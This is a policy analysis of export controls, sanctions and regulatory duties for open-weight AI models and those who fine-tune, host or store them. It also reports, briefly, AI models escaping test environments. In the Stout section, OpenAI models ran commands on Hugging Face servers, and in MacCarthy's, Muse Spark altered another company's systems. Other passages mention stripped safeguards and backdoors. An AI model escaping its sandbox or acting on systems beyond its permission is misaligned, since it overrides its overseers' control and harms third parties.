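BIS excluded open-weight models from the control, in line with what it called its general practice. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also excluded closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations. This was logical, since a foreign buyer could download something better. As a result, each major open release could remove closed models from the control, even if it came from a Chinese developer over which BIS had no influence.

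Under a provision reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, the EAR could also apply to weights trained abroad if they met the description in 4E091, depending on the facility that produced them and where they were going. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, this meant that a model trained on US-controlled hardware came under American export controls unless its developer published it.

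According to the Government Accountability Office, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. A press release doesn't repeal a regulation, so the law firm Pillsbury describes the rule as still codified and legally in effect, although Commerce does not enforce it. Pillsbury says that companies have to judge the risk themselves.

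According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS planned to rescind the rule formally by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. A company that exports very large closed models should check the current Commerce Control List before assuming that entry 4E091 has been removed. Publishers of open-weight models don't need to check, because the entry never covered those models.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

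On 12 June 2026 Commerce went much further with two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, it told Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of either model. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that this applied to every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time.

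According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, another American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, the models could find previously unknown software flaws and write working attacks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks after the first letter, once Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026).

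Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. It cited two legal grounds. The first was its statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for the second ground, but it knows of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

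The most important part for inference services is the theory that access to a model is an export. A foreign customer who queries a model in a Virginia data centre receives an answer, but the weights stay there. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export if the customer received neither technology nor source code. Those opinions were still on its website when it sent the letter. The January 2025 rule placed no new restrictions on access through application programming interfaces (APIs). Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought BIS lacked that authority.

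A practical argument supports the government's theory. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that someone who has the weights can remove restrictions, modify the model and study it. A customer with access gets only outputs, but may not need the weights if the output is a working attack. That is a good reason for Congress to consider regulating access, but it does not show that the existing regulations already do so.

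Another weakness, according to Mayer Brown, is that the letter did not identify the item for which Anthropic's models were required. The EAR defines technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Since Commerce has lifted the controls, the court may dismiss the case as moot without testing the theory.

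The theory should not apply to an inference service that runs an unchanged open-weight model, because Section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. The other ground came from the statute, so the government might argue that an exclusion in its own regulations does not limit that ground. The June letter did not test this argument.

Companies that run private models as a service have more reason to worry. Mayer Brown warns that BIS could apply the same reasoning to any company that sells AI cloud products, especially security tools that find vulnerabilities. On a broad reading, such a company might also need licences for its foreign engineers, though on a narrower one BIS was concerned only with the two models' offensive abilities. The firm suggests that BIS could replace individual letters with a temporary entry on the Commerce Control List, so that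 developers would at least know in advance which capabilities or thresholds concern the government.

### One fine-tune, supplied in three ways

Suppose a company in Ohio fine-tunes Granite to find flaws in the software that runs factories.

If the company posts the new weights on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, with no gate, they are published, and the company does not need a licence under the EAR or have to send a notice. It does not have to find out who downloads the model, even if some users work for a foreign army. But the exclusion starts only at publication, so a copy emailed to a customer in Seoul for testing a week earlier is an ordinary export. Section 734.7 does cover some material shared before publication, for instance with foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers, but it does not cover a copy sent to a customer for product testing.

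Now suppose the company keeps its modified Granite weights private and sends them to a manufacturer in São Paulo. IBM published the original model, but nobody else can download the modified weights, so the company is exporting an unpublished item. The same is true if it sends only an adapter. The company must classify what it sends and check the customer and the intended use. Unless a specific entry on the Commerce Control List covers the model, it is EAR99, and the company can send it to an ordinary Brazilian business without a licence. A model that writes working cyberattacks needs closer review, because the list has entries for software that generates or controls intrusion tools.

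ECCN 4E091 does not apply to a model of this size. The company would still need permission to send its private model to a customer in Iran. If it had posted the same model publicly, an Iranian user could have downloaded it without anyone violating the EAR.

In the third arrangement, the company keeps the weights on its own server and sells access through an API. Its foreign customers receive no export under the three advisory opinions, but they might under the June theory. An is-informed letter binds only its recipient, so this company does not have to seek a licence for every foreign user now. It should still record where its customers are and make sure it can cut off one country or group. Anthropic could not cut off access selectively and had to disable its models for everyone.

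If the Ohio company also publishes the weights, the June theory is much weaker, since the model is no longer subject to the EAR. Publishing is the easiest way to avoid export controls on the API, but it is the only one of the three arrangements that the company can never reverse. The company would still have to comply with the sanctions that the Treasury Department administers separately, which can prohibit selling a service to someone in an embargoed country even if its model is free to download.

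The Lisbon developer's position is simpler. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, 2021/821, exempts listed software and technology "in the public domain", which means available without restrictions on further dissemination other than copyright. Posting a model under an open licence should therefore need no authorisation, and the exemption requires no special notice for encryption. Because the exemption is part of the EU's control list, it is less clear how it affects Article 4, which lets national authorities require authorisation for unlisted items that may end up in weapons programmes. The exemption does not cover unpublished weights sold to a client outside the EU, but a model for drafting insurance letters is very unlikely to need authorisation. American law should not add any requirements, because the developer started from published weights and trained them in Portugal, and the new version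 reaches Hugging Face's servers as it is published.

### Entity List designation and sanctions

U.S. officials considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's export blacklist, the Entity List. SiliconANGLE reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later mentioned possible sanctions on laboratories that publish frontier models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials wanted export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones.

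An Entity List designation requires a licence to send the listed company items subject to the EAR. After Commerce listed Huawei in 2019, for example, Google stopped licensing its own Android apps for new Huawei phones, but Huawei could keep using the open-source part of Android because it was published. A designation doesn't stop anyone from receiving or using the listed company's products, so SiliconANGLE overstates its effect when it writes that one would have effectively banned American companies from accessing the laboratories' models without a licence.

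Treasury sanctions can go much further. If the department blocks a company, Americans must freeze any of its property they hold and may not deal with the company without permission.

| What a US redistributor does | Developer on the Entity List | Developer under blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, hosts or reposts published weights | Allowed | Unsettled |
| Publishes its own fine-tune for everyone | Allowed | Unsettled |
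| Pays the developer a licence fee or a share of revenue | Allowed | Prohibited without permission |
| Sends the developer unpublished weights or technical help | Licence needed if the material is subject to the EAR | Prohibited without permission |
| Buys access to the developer's own online service | Usually allowed | Prohibited without permission |

A model's licence could determine whether an American host can keep using it after its developer is sanctioned. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, American inference services that need a separate agreement to sell Kimi K3 could not sign or pay for one without the Treasury's permission. A service below the licence's revenue limit could keep running the weights without contacting Moonshot. A model under Apache 2.0 requires no separate agreement, so sanctions on its developer would have less effect.

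Even without an agreement, sanctions might apply to the weights if the sanctioned developer still has a property interest in them. There are two arguments against this. First, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most sanctions, prevents the President from restricting trade in informational materials, such as publications and films. Weights could count as informational materials, though no court seems to have decided this. Second, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Treasury could not block the self-running programs of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, because nobody could own or control them. A developer can't control copies of open weights either, but it may claim copyright in them and impose licence terms, which makes them look more like property. A large inference service would probably stop offering the model and wait for Treasury guidance.

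To keep Chinese weights out of American businesses, the government would need rules on what companies import or use. The Commerce Department can restrict foreign technology in US supply chains, and in 2024 it used that power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Undocumented derivatives would pose the same problem for a similar ban on models as for a disclosure rule.

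### Does the exclusion reward irrevocable release?

Under the published exclusion, the EAR applies fully to a company that keeps a dangerous model's weights private, even if it monitors its customers and can disable the model within minutes. But the EAR hardly applies to a company that uploads the same weights, even though foreign intelligence services can then keep them forever. If Anthropic had published Mythos 5, the government would have had much weaker grounds for the June letter and no way to recall the copies.

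*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exclusion limited the January 2025 control to a narrow class of models. CSIS worried that a foreign government could build AI on American chips and legally avoid American supervision of the result by publishing the weights.

A leading closed laboratory that earns billions by selling access is unlikely to give its weights away to avoid a licence application. The incentive to publish may matter more to fine-tuners, who often earn little from the weights and can't afford an export lawyer. For the Ohio company, publishing could be cheaper than checking every foreign customer.

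Supporters of the exclusion rely partly on free speech. A rule requiring permission to upload weights would resemble the encryption licences that the Ninth Circuit panel condemned. But the precedents apply imperfectly to weights, because judges protected source code on the grounds that people read it and use it to explain ideas. People don't read a model's eight billion numbers, and in that respect weights are closer to object code, whose status the panel left open. The Ohio company has a somewhat better argument than a company in California, since the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger* is binding in Ohio and holds that a medium can be protected even if it has a functional use. Even there, a court would consider the model's function when deciding how far the government may regulate it, and would expect evidence of real harm.

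Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. This is sound advice for a government that wants its rules to survive a court challenge. The panel's objections in *Bernstein* suggest that those protections would involve narrow criteria, a short deadline for licensing decisions and quick access to a judge. A letter like the one Anthropic received, which took effect at once and had no end date, would be a poor model for regulating publication.

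The other main argument is that restrictions would not work. An article in Just Security predicts that attempts to restrict open models would be porous and ineffective, and would disrupt innovation and American influence. Another, from August 2026, accepts that export controls can gain time and still work for some chipmaking equipment, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI when fine-tuners and developers on every continent share their work. An American licence requirement would also leave Chinese developers free to publish, and American companies already build many of their large open models on Chinese ones.

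The argument that export controls would be futile is a very strong reason to leave redistributors alone. If a thousand people have already downloaded a model, stopping an American volunteer from posting a 4-bit copy protects nobody. The argument is much weaker for a first release, because there may be only one copy before the upload and a control could still work. The exclusion for published material treats both cases the same. Fine-tuners can fall into either case. Most add little to what is already public, but someone who trains a model to write attacks on power stations may be releasing something new.

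Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to assess and reduce risks, as developers of closed models do. This requirement would cover first releases without asking customs officials to track copies, but it would have little effect on developers outside American jurisdiction.

Khawam accepts that developers lose control of published weights, but argues that export controls can still work if applied only at the right chokepoints. BIS has several available, under rules that already exist or that officials have tried. It can control exports of advanced chips and unpublished weights and, more controversially, try to control access to hosted models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants to focus on chips and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", SiliconANGLE reports, although his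 company sells closed models that compete with them.

Chokepoints work best for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters needs expensive data-centre hardware, so limits on chips or cloud services can slow foreign users down even after the weights are public. Chip controls will not stop someone from using a model that runs on a laptop. If regulators chose inference services as a chokepoint, those services would have to screen foreign customers for models that the customers could download for free, which would make sense only for models that few customers can run themselves.

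## Which arrangements fit fine-tuners and hosts

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, most duties fall on whoever supplies a product commercially. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act depend on how much training someone did, the Digital Services Act applies to whoever stores other people's files, and American export law mainly concerns models that the public can't download. Lawmakers who write rules for fine-tuners and hosts could borrow any of these triggers. Five questions help to judge whether a duty suits the person who would have it:

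1. Does the person know the relevant facts, or could they find them out cheaply?
2. Can they control the risk?
3. Do they have the money, staff and equipment to comply?
4. Can an authority find them?
5. Would compliance reduce harm?

A duty can do well on the first four criteria and still be pointless. For example, requiring a volunteer who compresses models to file the compression settings with a ministry would make nobody safer, even though the volunteer knows the settings, chooses what to upload, could write the settings down in minutes and may post under their real name.

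### Correcting a program and correcting a model

Lawmakers built the Cyber Resilience Act around a routine in which someone reports a flaw, the maker writes a patch, and users install it. This works fairly well for software, even though old copies stay in circulation just as old weights do, because flawed software usually endangers the people who run it, so they want the patch. But if a model can write malware, the victim may never have downloaded the model, and the attacker using it has no reason to install a version that refuses.

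A model's ability to find flaws in factory software may not be a defect. Engineers and extortionists can both use it, and a developer who trained it away would take it from both. A duty to fix defects does not help when the model is working as intended.

Genuine errors are also harder to correct in a model than in software. A programmer can usually find the faulty lines, change them and test the result, but nobody can point to the weights that make a model give the wrong dose of a medicine, and retraining it on correct doses may change its other answers. Still, honest users would switch to a better version if they heard about it, as they would if a pickle file contained malicious code or a loading script was broken. A security contact and a public warning are therefore as useful for these problems as they are for software.

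These arrangements do very little about deliberate misuse. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face holds thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues want governments to strengthen the likely targets as well as the models, for example through stricter cybersecurity standards for power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening can stop a dangerous customer whichever model they used.

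### How concentrated downloads and hosting are

In March 2026, Hugging Face reported that its 200 most popular models, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July. The top ten had 24.8% of that group's downloads, and the top 500 had 79.1%. A duty that applied only above a high download count would therefore cover few uploaders but a large share of downloads.

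Download counts are a poor guide to danger, though. The model with the most downloads in Friedman's sample, 255.4 million, was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers for search programs and cannot generate text. Hugging Face says that automated systems inflate the counts of small models by repeatedly fetching the same files. A download threshold would make sense for duties to document a model or warn its users, but not for deciding which models need safety tests.

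Some of the most influential redistributors are not large companies. According to Hugging Face, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and the people who compress and adapt models now "steer a meaningful portion" of what typical users can run. The summer report that Constellation Research quotes ranks Unsloth, which posts compressed copies, as the third-largest source of derivatives. Interest in a model peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average, so an authority that took three months to examine a fine-tune would finish after most people had moved on.

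Hugging Face dominates storage of open-weight models, but well over a hundred inference services compete to run them for customers. Someone refused by one service can often find the same weights at another.

Relying on one repository makes rules easier to apply, but it is also a security risk. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped a test environment and run commands on Hugging Face's production servers. An intruder with enough access could replace popular model files with altered ones. The operator of a large repository knows its servers, controls them and can afford to protect them. A duty to secure them, and to publish hashes so that users can check their downloads, would fit the operator well on all five counts.

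### Five people under six designs

The table applies six designs to five people. In the final design, anyone may publish but must notify an authority, as publishers of some encryption code still must.

| Design | Individual posting a free adapter | Volunteer posting compressed copies | Non-profit lab doing large-scale training | Company selling access to a fine-tuned Chinese model | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
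| Exempt non-commercial sharing | Good for most, but also frees the few who intend harm | Good; heavy duties would probably end the work | Poor; it could afford tests but would not have to run them | No effect, because it charges | Good for free storage, if takedown rules still apply |
| Steward tier | Poor; a steward's duties assume an organisation | Poor for one person, possible for a large account | Good; it can run a security contact and keep records | Too light, because it controls the running model | Poor; it does not support most of the models it stores |
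| Full duties on commercial suppliers | No effect while the adapter is free | No effect while the copies are free | No effect unless it sells something | Good for its service and its own changes, poor for the original training | Poor for storage, reasonable for paid hosting |
| Threshold of modification | Exempts nearly everyone, including people who strip safeguards | Good; compression stays far below it | Good; the lab can describe its own training | Usually no effect, because most fine-tuning is too small | No effect, because it changes nothing |
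| Duties on hosts | Good for removing a harmful adapter after a complaint | Good for labels and warnings | Weak; the lab knows more than any host | Good; it sees requests and can refuse them | Good for specific files, poor for judging every upload |
| Free publication with notice | Weak; officials could not read all the notices | Good if the upload form creates the notice | Good, above all before release | Weak unless its customers also receive the notice | Good as the place that collects notices |

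**The individual** who publishes an adapter knows what data went into it and can delete its page, but usually has no budget for testing. Most adapters change a model's style or teach it a narrow task, so formal duties would burden many people and protect almost nobody. However, someone who makes an adapter to help people commit fraud knows its purpose and could choose not to publish it. A ban on knowingly supplying such an adapter would not burden honest people, but it would have to depend on intent, since safety researchers also train models that do not refuse. Authorities may be unable to find an author who uses a pseudonym, so they would also need the repository to remove the file.

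A volunteer who fine-tunes a model can name the parent model and carry over its licence and warnings in a few minutes. A repository could require this information before accepting an upload, so no authority would need to find the volunteer. If researchers later discovered a backdoor in the parent model, they could use these records to identify the copies that probably contained it. Some entries would be false, though software that compares weights could catch some of them. Requiring volunteers to document the parent model's original training would be useless because they never saw it.

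**The non-profit lab** is a poor candidate for an exemption based on money. Charging nothing does not make its model safer, and a lab that can pay for the training, or get the computing donated, can usually afford to test the result. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, reaching the one-third threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $2.4 million. The lab also chose the data, has a legal address and decides when to publish.

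A company that fine-tunes a Qwen model to answer bank customers' questions and sells access to it can be expected to identify the base model, test its own changes, act on abuse and warn customers before switching versions. It cannot describe Alibaba's training data or guarantee the weights, but it can document its checks, as manufacturers do for components. Government could supply some of the missing knowledge. Axios reports that the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models. An advisory that identified weaknesses in particular versions would help this company much more than a general warning.

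**The repository** can remove a file or attach a warning to it, but it can't work out what three million models are capable of. Duties suit it best when somebody else identifies the problem, such as a court, the victim of a deepfake or a researcher who has found a backdoor. A repository run by volunteers would need lighter duties than Hugging Face, because even a modest number of complaints could take more time than the volunteers have.

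### What a steward of a model family could do

A foundation that supported a model family such as Granite could follow open-source practice by registering the official versions with their hashes, receiving reports of problems and publishing warnings that name the affected versions. It could also provide standard tests to run before and after training, so that fine-tuners with little money could find out whether they had weakened the model's safeguards.

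If a researcher found a backdoor in one of the base models, the steward could handle it much as a software foundation handles a vulnerability:

1. The researcher reports the backdoor privately, and the steward confirms it.
2. The original developer prepares corrected weights.
3. The repository puts a warning on the old version and on every model that lists it as a parent.
4. Fine-tuners rebuild their models from the corrected version.

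How much has to be rebuilt depends on the type of derivative. An adapter's author can load the adapter with the corrected base model and rerun the tests, though the adapter may work badly because it was trained to fit the old weights. Someone who published a full fine-tune has to train again, and someone who published a merge needs new component models.

A steward of Qwen could not supervise all this for every derivative. Starting with the most downloaded derivatives would reach many users quickly, but it would miss models whose uploaders left the parent field blank.

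The steward should report a dangerous ability privately to the developer, the main inference services and the responsible authority. Software researchers usually publish the details of a flaw once a patch exists, but there is no equivalent patch for weights that people have already downloaded. Publishing instructions for drawing out the ability would therefore mainly help attackers. Even then, the steward could not stop anyone from using the copies they already had.

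It is also unclear who would do the job. The original developer knows the model best, but often earns money from it and may not want to publicise its faults. An outside foundation is more independent but may lack the training data and code. The Open Source Initiative points out that when developers withhold both, their decisions become the defaults for everyone downstream. Such a foundation could show that a model gives wrong doses and train it further, but could not examine the data that caused the error.

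The nearest existing example is the Linux Foundation, which maintains OpenMDW-1.1, the licence under which Nvidia released its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, according to Tom's Hardware. Maintaining a licence helps redistributors understand their rights, but it does not make the foundation responsible for how any model behaves.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese models started a public argument about open weights in general. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an industry letter dated 24 July and signed by more than 200 organisations, including Hugging Face, Together AI, Fireworks, Unsloth and the Linux Foundation. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort and that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to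 decline to sign.

The signatories' economic case is strong. Open weights let a hospital or a small company adapt an advanced model without training one from scratch, keep its data on its own machines and avoid dependence on a single supplier. Competition among developers and inference services also pushes prices down.

On security, they concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use advanced AI. Closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Researchers will find more of a model's weaknesses if many of them can examine it.

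This argument is stronger for flaws such as backdoors and biased answers than for misuse. Outside researchers can find such flaws in open weights, and honest users will act on the discovery. The comparison with open-source software fails for misuse, because publishing a safer version does not affect people who prefer the dangerous one. The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a service that can change its model at any time, but by the time anyone has demonstrated harm from a first release of weights, it is too late to withdraw the model.

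Many signatories run, store or modify open-weight models for a living and would have to comply with any new rules. This may explain why they ask for more computing power, shared datasets and evaluation tools but propose no duties for themselves, though it does not refute their arguments.

Dario Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published within days, rejects a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for war or repression. Stopping American companies from running Chinese weights would not reduce that danger, and the most worrying model might be one that China never publishes. He also fears that people will use open models for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Banning American businesses from using the models would not prevent those attacks either, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

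Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei and the signatories disagree most clearly about who gains from wide access. Amodei doubts that it necessarily favours defenders, particularly in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years, and would settle the question by testing.

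David Sacks calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", according to Fortune (2026), meaning that the company uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily meet. This would be a serious objection to a law that required every fine-tuner to run biological tests. The objection is weaker against a proposal that exempts most models, though its strength depends largely on where officials set the threshold for exemption and who pays for the tests.

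The reply leaves open an important question for redistributors, which is how to decide when a fine-tuned version of a model that passed its test needs another test. Testing every version would be impossible, but some need it, such as one that a lab has trained on trillions of additional tokens of biology papers.

### Why the White House framework leaves out open weights

The White House's voluntary review of advanced models excludes open-weight models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During a 30-day government review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

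Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons for the exclusion: anyone can remove an open model's safeguards after the review, which would make the review fairly ineffective, and the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. A third, practical reason is that the security conditions suit a large company but would be very hard to meet for a project whose contributors work in public from several countries.

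The exclusion may not last. Officials told industry representatives on 4 August that they were considering including open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) described a WIRED report that the government would include open models once they reached frontier capability. According to 凤凰网's account of that report, a White House official expected the change within months and named Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as the benchmark. Officials feared that companies would avoid cheaper open models because only closed ones had government approval. They also worried that a test of up to 30 days would slow development.

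Nobody outside the process can easily check what has changed since. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still listed the framework's coverage as an open question in mid-October. The secrecy is especially awkward for small developers, because a start-up that fine-tunes a very capable open model cannot prepare for rules it has not seen. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

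In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published by Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy (2026) argues against the exclusion. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing it less for that reason. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site.

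MacCarthy answers the objection that people can remove an open model's safeguards by pointing out that they can do the same to closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is only partly convincing, because the provider of a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account, and the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. A better answer is that a review can measure what a model does after testers have removed its safeguards. That result would remain useful however many modified versions appeared later.

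MacCarthy would ban models that fail. Critics reply that honest companies would obey while criminals downloaded the weights abroad. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun bans disarm only the law-abiding, and notes that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, where fewer people would find it. Like export controls, it would work best for very large models and before the weights spread. MacCarthy accepts that foreign services are a serious gap and wants cooperation with China to close it.

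### Duties for firms that provide access

Stout would focus instead on firms that provide access to models, arguing that they may be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties who can prevent misuse at the lowest cost. These firms see new accounts, payments, users' attempts to hide their location and patterns of requests. Stout's main example is distillation. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look suspicious for a single customer, so only a company that can compare thousands of accounts is likely to notice the pattern.

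Courts are also more likely to uphold controls on services, such as rules about whom a business may serve, than a ban on a free model file. Stout notes that courts relied on the sanctions exemption for informational materials when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Challengers to a ban on a free model file would raise the same defence.

Stout's case is strongest for closed models, where the provider controls all access. An inference service that runs open weights knows as much about its customers but has much less control over the model. If it closes a fraudster's account, the fraudster can try a competitor or run a smaller model at home. Duties on one service would therefore achieve little unless its main competitors had them too. Monitoring would also reduce the privacy that leads many businesses to choose open-weight models. A reasonable duty might require a service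 to investigate specific signs of abuse and keep limited records, without reading every conversation.

### Deciding the risk before release

Duties for later redistributors would matter less if developers dealt with the most serious risks before publishing. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which the way a model may be released depends on how safe its developer has shown it to be. Government safety institutes and specialists would define the threats and set the thresholds. Most models could still be open. A more dangerous model with clear scientific value might be available only to verified researchers, as some medical databases are, or stay in a sandbox where people can query it but not copy the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

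OpenAI did part of this before releasing gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and measured the result, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. It concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available, and released the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

The original developer is well placed to do this kind of testing. It knows the training data, has the money, is easy to find and still has the only copy of the model. Because the testers imitate a hostile fine-tuner, one evaluation can cover many modifications that use too little compute to meet a compute threshold. Someone who makes an ordinary adapter would then need no test, while the non-profit lab would need a new one because it had added far more training than the original testers tried.

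The standard OpenAI used is less satisfactory because if each developer only has to show that its model is no worse than existing ones, one careless release lowers the standard for everyone who follows. A fixed threshold would avoid this, but it might stop an American developer from publishing a model when people could already download a comparable one from a Chinese developer. The restriction would then do little for safety and would deprive American fine-tuners of a model to build on.

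Restricted access would exclude the volunteers and small companies that now adapt most models, and it would depend on every approved user keeping the weights secret. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Developers are working on models that resist harmful retraining and on methods that erase dangerous knowledge. These protections might eventually help, but Petropoulos and colleagues report criticism that they damage useful abilities or fail against determined users. Until they improve, a developer deciding whether to publish should assume that someone will remove the safeguards.
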